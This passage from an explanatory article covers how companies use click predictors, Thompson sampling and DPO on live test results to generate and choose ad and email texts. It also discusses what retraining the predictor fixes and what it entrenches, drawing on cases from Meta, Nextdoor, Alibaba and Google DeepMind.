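The researchers conclude that a company should use the predictor to choose a slate of texts to test, then pick from that slate based on how people behave. A predictor can be useful for this even if the text it ranks first is poor, as long as a slate small enough to test contains some very good texts.

How much the predictor contributed is less clear. Its ranking of the finished texts was hardly better than chance. The test also had four times as many refined texts as human ones, so if both kinds were equally good, refined texts would still take all six top places about 24% of the time. And it included no texts that the language model wrote without the predictor's help. The held-out scores suggest that one round of guidance improves the texts, but a live comparison would be better evidence.

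If the three batches of emails were the same size, each text in the first batch went to about 34,000 people, so a 45% lead is unlikely to be luck. The best refined text also beat the best human one in two further tests, by 46.7% in a push-notification campaign with 13 texts and by 36.2% in another email campaign with 32.

#### Making the test cheaper

Testing 50 texts equally means sending most people a weak one. Thompson sampling reduces this by giving each text a share of the next batch equal to the current probability that it is the best. If text A got 3 opens from its first 10 emails and text B got 2, A has a 68% chance of being better, assuming every open rate was equally likely beforehand, so it gets 68% of the next batch. If the counts were 30 and 20 out of 100, A would get about 95%. Weak texts get less traffic as the evidence against them builds up, while uncertain ones keep getting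 some.

Lee and colleagues simulated 100,000 emails using the open rates from their test. They compared Thompson sampling with an equal split on a slate of 30 refined and 10 human texts. Thompson sampling reduced the average loss per email, measured against sending everyone the best text, by about 65%. It didn't improve the final choice, because both methods almost always found a text that beat the best human one. With only the predictor's top ten refined texts in the slate, neither method could ever find such a text.

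Advertisers used Thompson sampling well before this. *TextBO* (2025) lists earlier studies, including a financial firm's display campaign and an experiment at JD.com. These all used it to choose among a fixed set of options, whereas Meta used the predictor to help write the options.

The main test measured email opens, which come even earlier than clicks. A vague or alarming subject line can get more opens without producing any sales, and the researchers did not report purchase data.

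#### When a higher score brings nothing

Nextdoor's best predictor was mediocre, picking the better of two subject lines 67% of the time, but it still gave some limited help. Without a predictor, ChatGPT's best subject lines reduced visits by 2.8% compared with using the opening words of each post. When the predictor chose between ChatGPT's line and the opening words, visits rose by 1%.

Choosing among more lines looked even better offline, where the best of five generated lines had a predicted score 42% higher than a single line. But in a live test, Zeng and colleagues found no clear gain over choosing between two lines. They suspect that a technical difference in how this test stored its texts added noise, which may have hidden a small gain, but the 42% was still almost no guide to what users would do.

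### Training on the results of live tests

Live results can also train the generator. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba tested generated product titles against human-written ones, then trained the generator with DPO on preferences that all came from real clicks.

Their first attempt, with 50,000 pairs, produced titles that beat the human ones for only 42.1% of products. The researchers attribute this to pairs with too few views. A generator trained on pairs from products with at most 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on pairs from products with more than 500.

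They made two changes. To get better candidates, they had the generator imitate the style of successful titles, a different one for each draft. It wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, and a two-week test produced 500,000 pairs in which the generated title had won. They then gave each pair a weight:

weight = gain × confidence

Gain is the title's lead in CTR divided by the largest lead for that product, times 2.5. Confidence is 1 if the generated title also won in a second group of shoppers, who saw the same titles under the same settings, and 0.5 otherwise. If a title leads by 0.4 percentage points, the largest lead for that product is 0.8 and the title doesn't win in the second group, its gain is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and its confidence is 0.5, so its weight is 1.25 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

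| Training | Products where the generated title won | Change in CTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO without weights | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| With confidence | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| With confidence and gain | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Most of the improvement over the first attempt came from better candidates and ten times as many pairs, before the weights were added. The weights are also fairly weak at filtering out luck. If two titles are equally good, the second group will still agree with the first group half the time, so the pair gets an average confidence of 0.75, not much less than a pair with a real difference. And if all of a product's titles are equally good, the one that does best by chance still gets the full gain.

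Since late 2024, Alibaba has used the generator for all its advertising traffic. CTR is 1.11% higher than with human-written titles, and revenue per thousand views is 1.02% higher. These gains are much smaller than the 4.76% in the two-week test, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. But the revenue gain is nearly as large as the CTR gain, which is reassuring because clickbait would probably have raised clicks much more than revenue.

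### What retraining repairs

Retraining the predictor on test results for the generator's own texts works best against errors caused by a lack of data. For example, a phrase with no effect on clicks might win all five of its logged pairs by luck. The generator learns to overuse it, so the phrase soon appears in 50 new tests, where it wins about 25. Its record is now about 30 out of 55, which gives the retrained predictor little basis for scoring it highly. The generator tends to exploit the predictor's errors, so its texts provide data where the predictor was wrong.

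Retraining also fills gaps in what the predictor has learned about machine-written text and keeps the predictor up to date. At Baidu, Wei and colleagues update their CTR predictor every day by training the previous day's version on new clicks.

How often to retrain depends partly on how much data each schedule needs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared three schedules for a 9-billion-parameter chatbot at Google DeepMind. The first fitted the reward model once, the second refitted it from scratch after every 25,600 choices between answers, and the third updated both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 choices. Both repeated schedules did much better than fitting once. The best version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the single fit's performance with 200,000.

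That version also chose which answers to ask about. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each estimated which answer would win in every possible pair. The system then requested a judgment on the pair whose estimates varied most. An advertiser could choose which drafts to run in the same way. This is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's earlier finding that choosing what to ask about worked no better than choosing at random. However, the judgments came from a larger reward model standing in for people. They were available immediately, whereas an ad needs thousands of impressions before its result means much.

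Continuous updating can also fail badly. The same team found that earlier methods improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which made each update raise the probability of a preferred answer slightly more than it lowered the other's. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple continuous updating drove a reward model's accuracy down towards chance and left the generator worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates fixed the problem.

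One likely danger is that the predictor forgets what earlier tests showed. Suppose the first generator puts "official" in every ad, and live tests show that the word does not help. The retrained generator stops using it, so the next batch of data has no examples of it. A predictor fitted only to that batch may overrate "official" again. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem for a reward trained to distinguish a student model's answers from a teacher's. Its remedy is to mix a fixed share of older outputs into each update.

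Wolf and colleagues, whose four-round experiment favoured keeping all the old data, also tried less demanding alternatives. Taking an equal-sized sample from every round worked less well. Averaging the old reward models also worked less well at the smaller of two model sizes, but came close at the larger. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the latest generator and the version it had started from. This improved results on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

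### What retraining entrenches

New data cannot correct a predictor's error if the company's way of collecting the data repeats that error. The simplest case is a predictor that labels its own training data. If it overrates the word "free", it will label the ad with "free" as the winner, and retraining on that label will strengthen the error. Huang and colleagues tested a simple method of this kind as a baseline for their own. It raised win rates by one or two points in dialogue but lowered them from about 75% to 67% in summarisation.

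Real clicks can have a similar problem when the predictor decides which texts people see. When Nextdoor's predictor chose ChatGPT's subject line, users preferred that line 67% of the time, but the predictor chose only 37% of the ChatGPT lines that users preferred. If Nextdoor had shown only the predictor's choices, it would have collected no clicks on the other 63%, and a retrained predictor would probably have kept rejecting lines like them.

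Nextdoor avoids this by keeping two groups of users outside the predictor's control. One group always gets the opening words of the post, and the other always gets ChatGPT's line. Each day the company checks the predictor against the clicks of these two groups, and it retrains the predictor if accuracy has dropped by more than 10%. The check needs only about 200 posts to detect a fall from 67% to 60%. Zeng and colleagues still see a weakness in scoring each post only once, because the system cannot correct a bad choice after the clicks come in.

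Alibaba's pairs also contain no example of a human title beating a generated one, because the researchers kept only the generated titles that had won. Training on such pairs could train the generator to always favor its own style. Adding the generated titles that lost would provide examples of where the human writers did better.

Adaptive tests can also distort the training data. Thompson sampling gives the winning texts more traffic in later batches, when the day, the audience and the competing ads may all be different. For their two supporting tests, Lee and colleagues therefore compared texts only on the first batch, which they had split equally. A company would be wise to retrain on that batch for the same reason. If the platform chooses who sees each ad, as Facebook's auction does, the predictor will attribute effects of the audience to the text, and more data will only reinforce the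 error.

Against false promises that sell, retraining only makes the predictor more confident in rewarding them.

### Slow purchases and small audiences

All of these checks are harder with purchases. Thompson sampling needs quick results, and early purchases can favor the worse text. In the mattress example, "Sale ends tonight" led by 8 purchases to 5 after one day, so it would get nearly 80% of the next batch, even though the other ad eventually sells almost twice as much. Purchases are also too rare to sort a large slate. At the rates in the Taobao logs, separating two texts whose sales differ by 45% takes about 240,000 impressions of each, or 12 million for a slate of 50, and smaller differences take far more.

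A company can still use purchases to check the generator as a whole, by showing generated ads to one random group of customers and human-written ads to another, then comparing total purchases across all products. It would need four million impressions per group to detect a 10% difference in purchases, as many as it would need to compare just two texts. The test could run for months, long enough to count late purchases and returns. It would show whether the predicted gains appeared in actual purchases, but not which ads were bad.

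Lee and colleagues do not expect their results to hold everywhere, citing smaller advertisers, slow conversions, heavily regulated products and companies whose past tests cover only a narrow range of texts. A small advertiser could borrow a predictor fitted to many companies' experiments. This predictor would be less noisy than one fitted only to the advertiser's own experiments, but it might miss what is distinctive about its customers. The researchers left comparing the two for later work.

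A shop that borrowed a predictor would still need its own traffic for a live test. With 20,000 email subscribers, it could send each of 50 texts to only 400 people. At an open rate of 20%, each text would get about 80 opens, but the top one of 50 equally good texts would get about 98 by chance. The shop could recognise a text that was 45% better, which would get about 116 opens, but not one that was 10% better. It could not choose a text by purchases, because at Taobao's rate the entire mailing would bring about four purchases.
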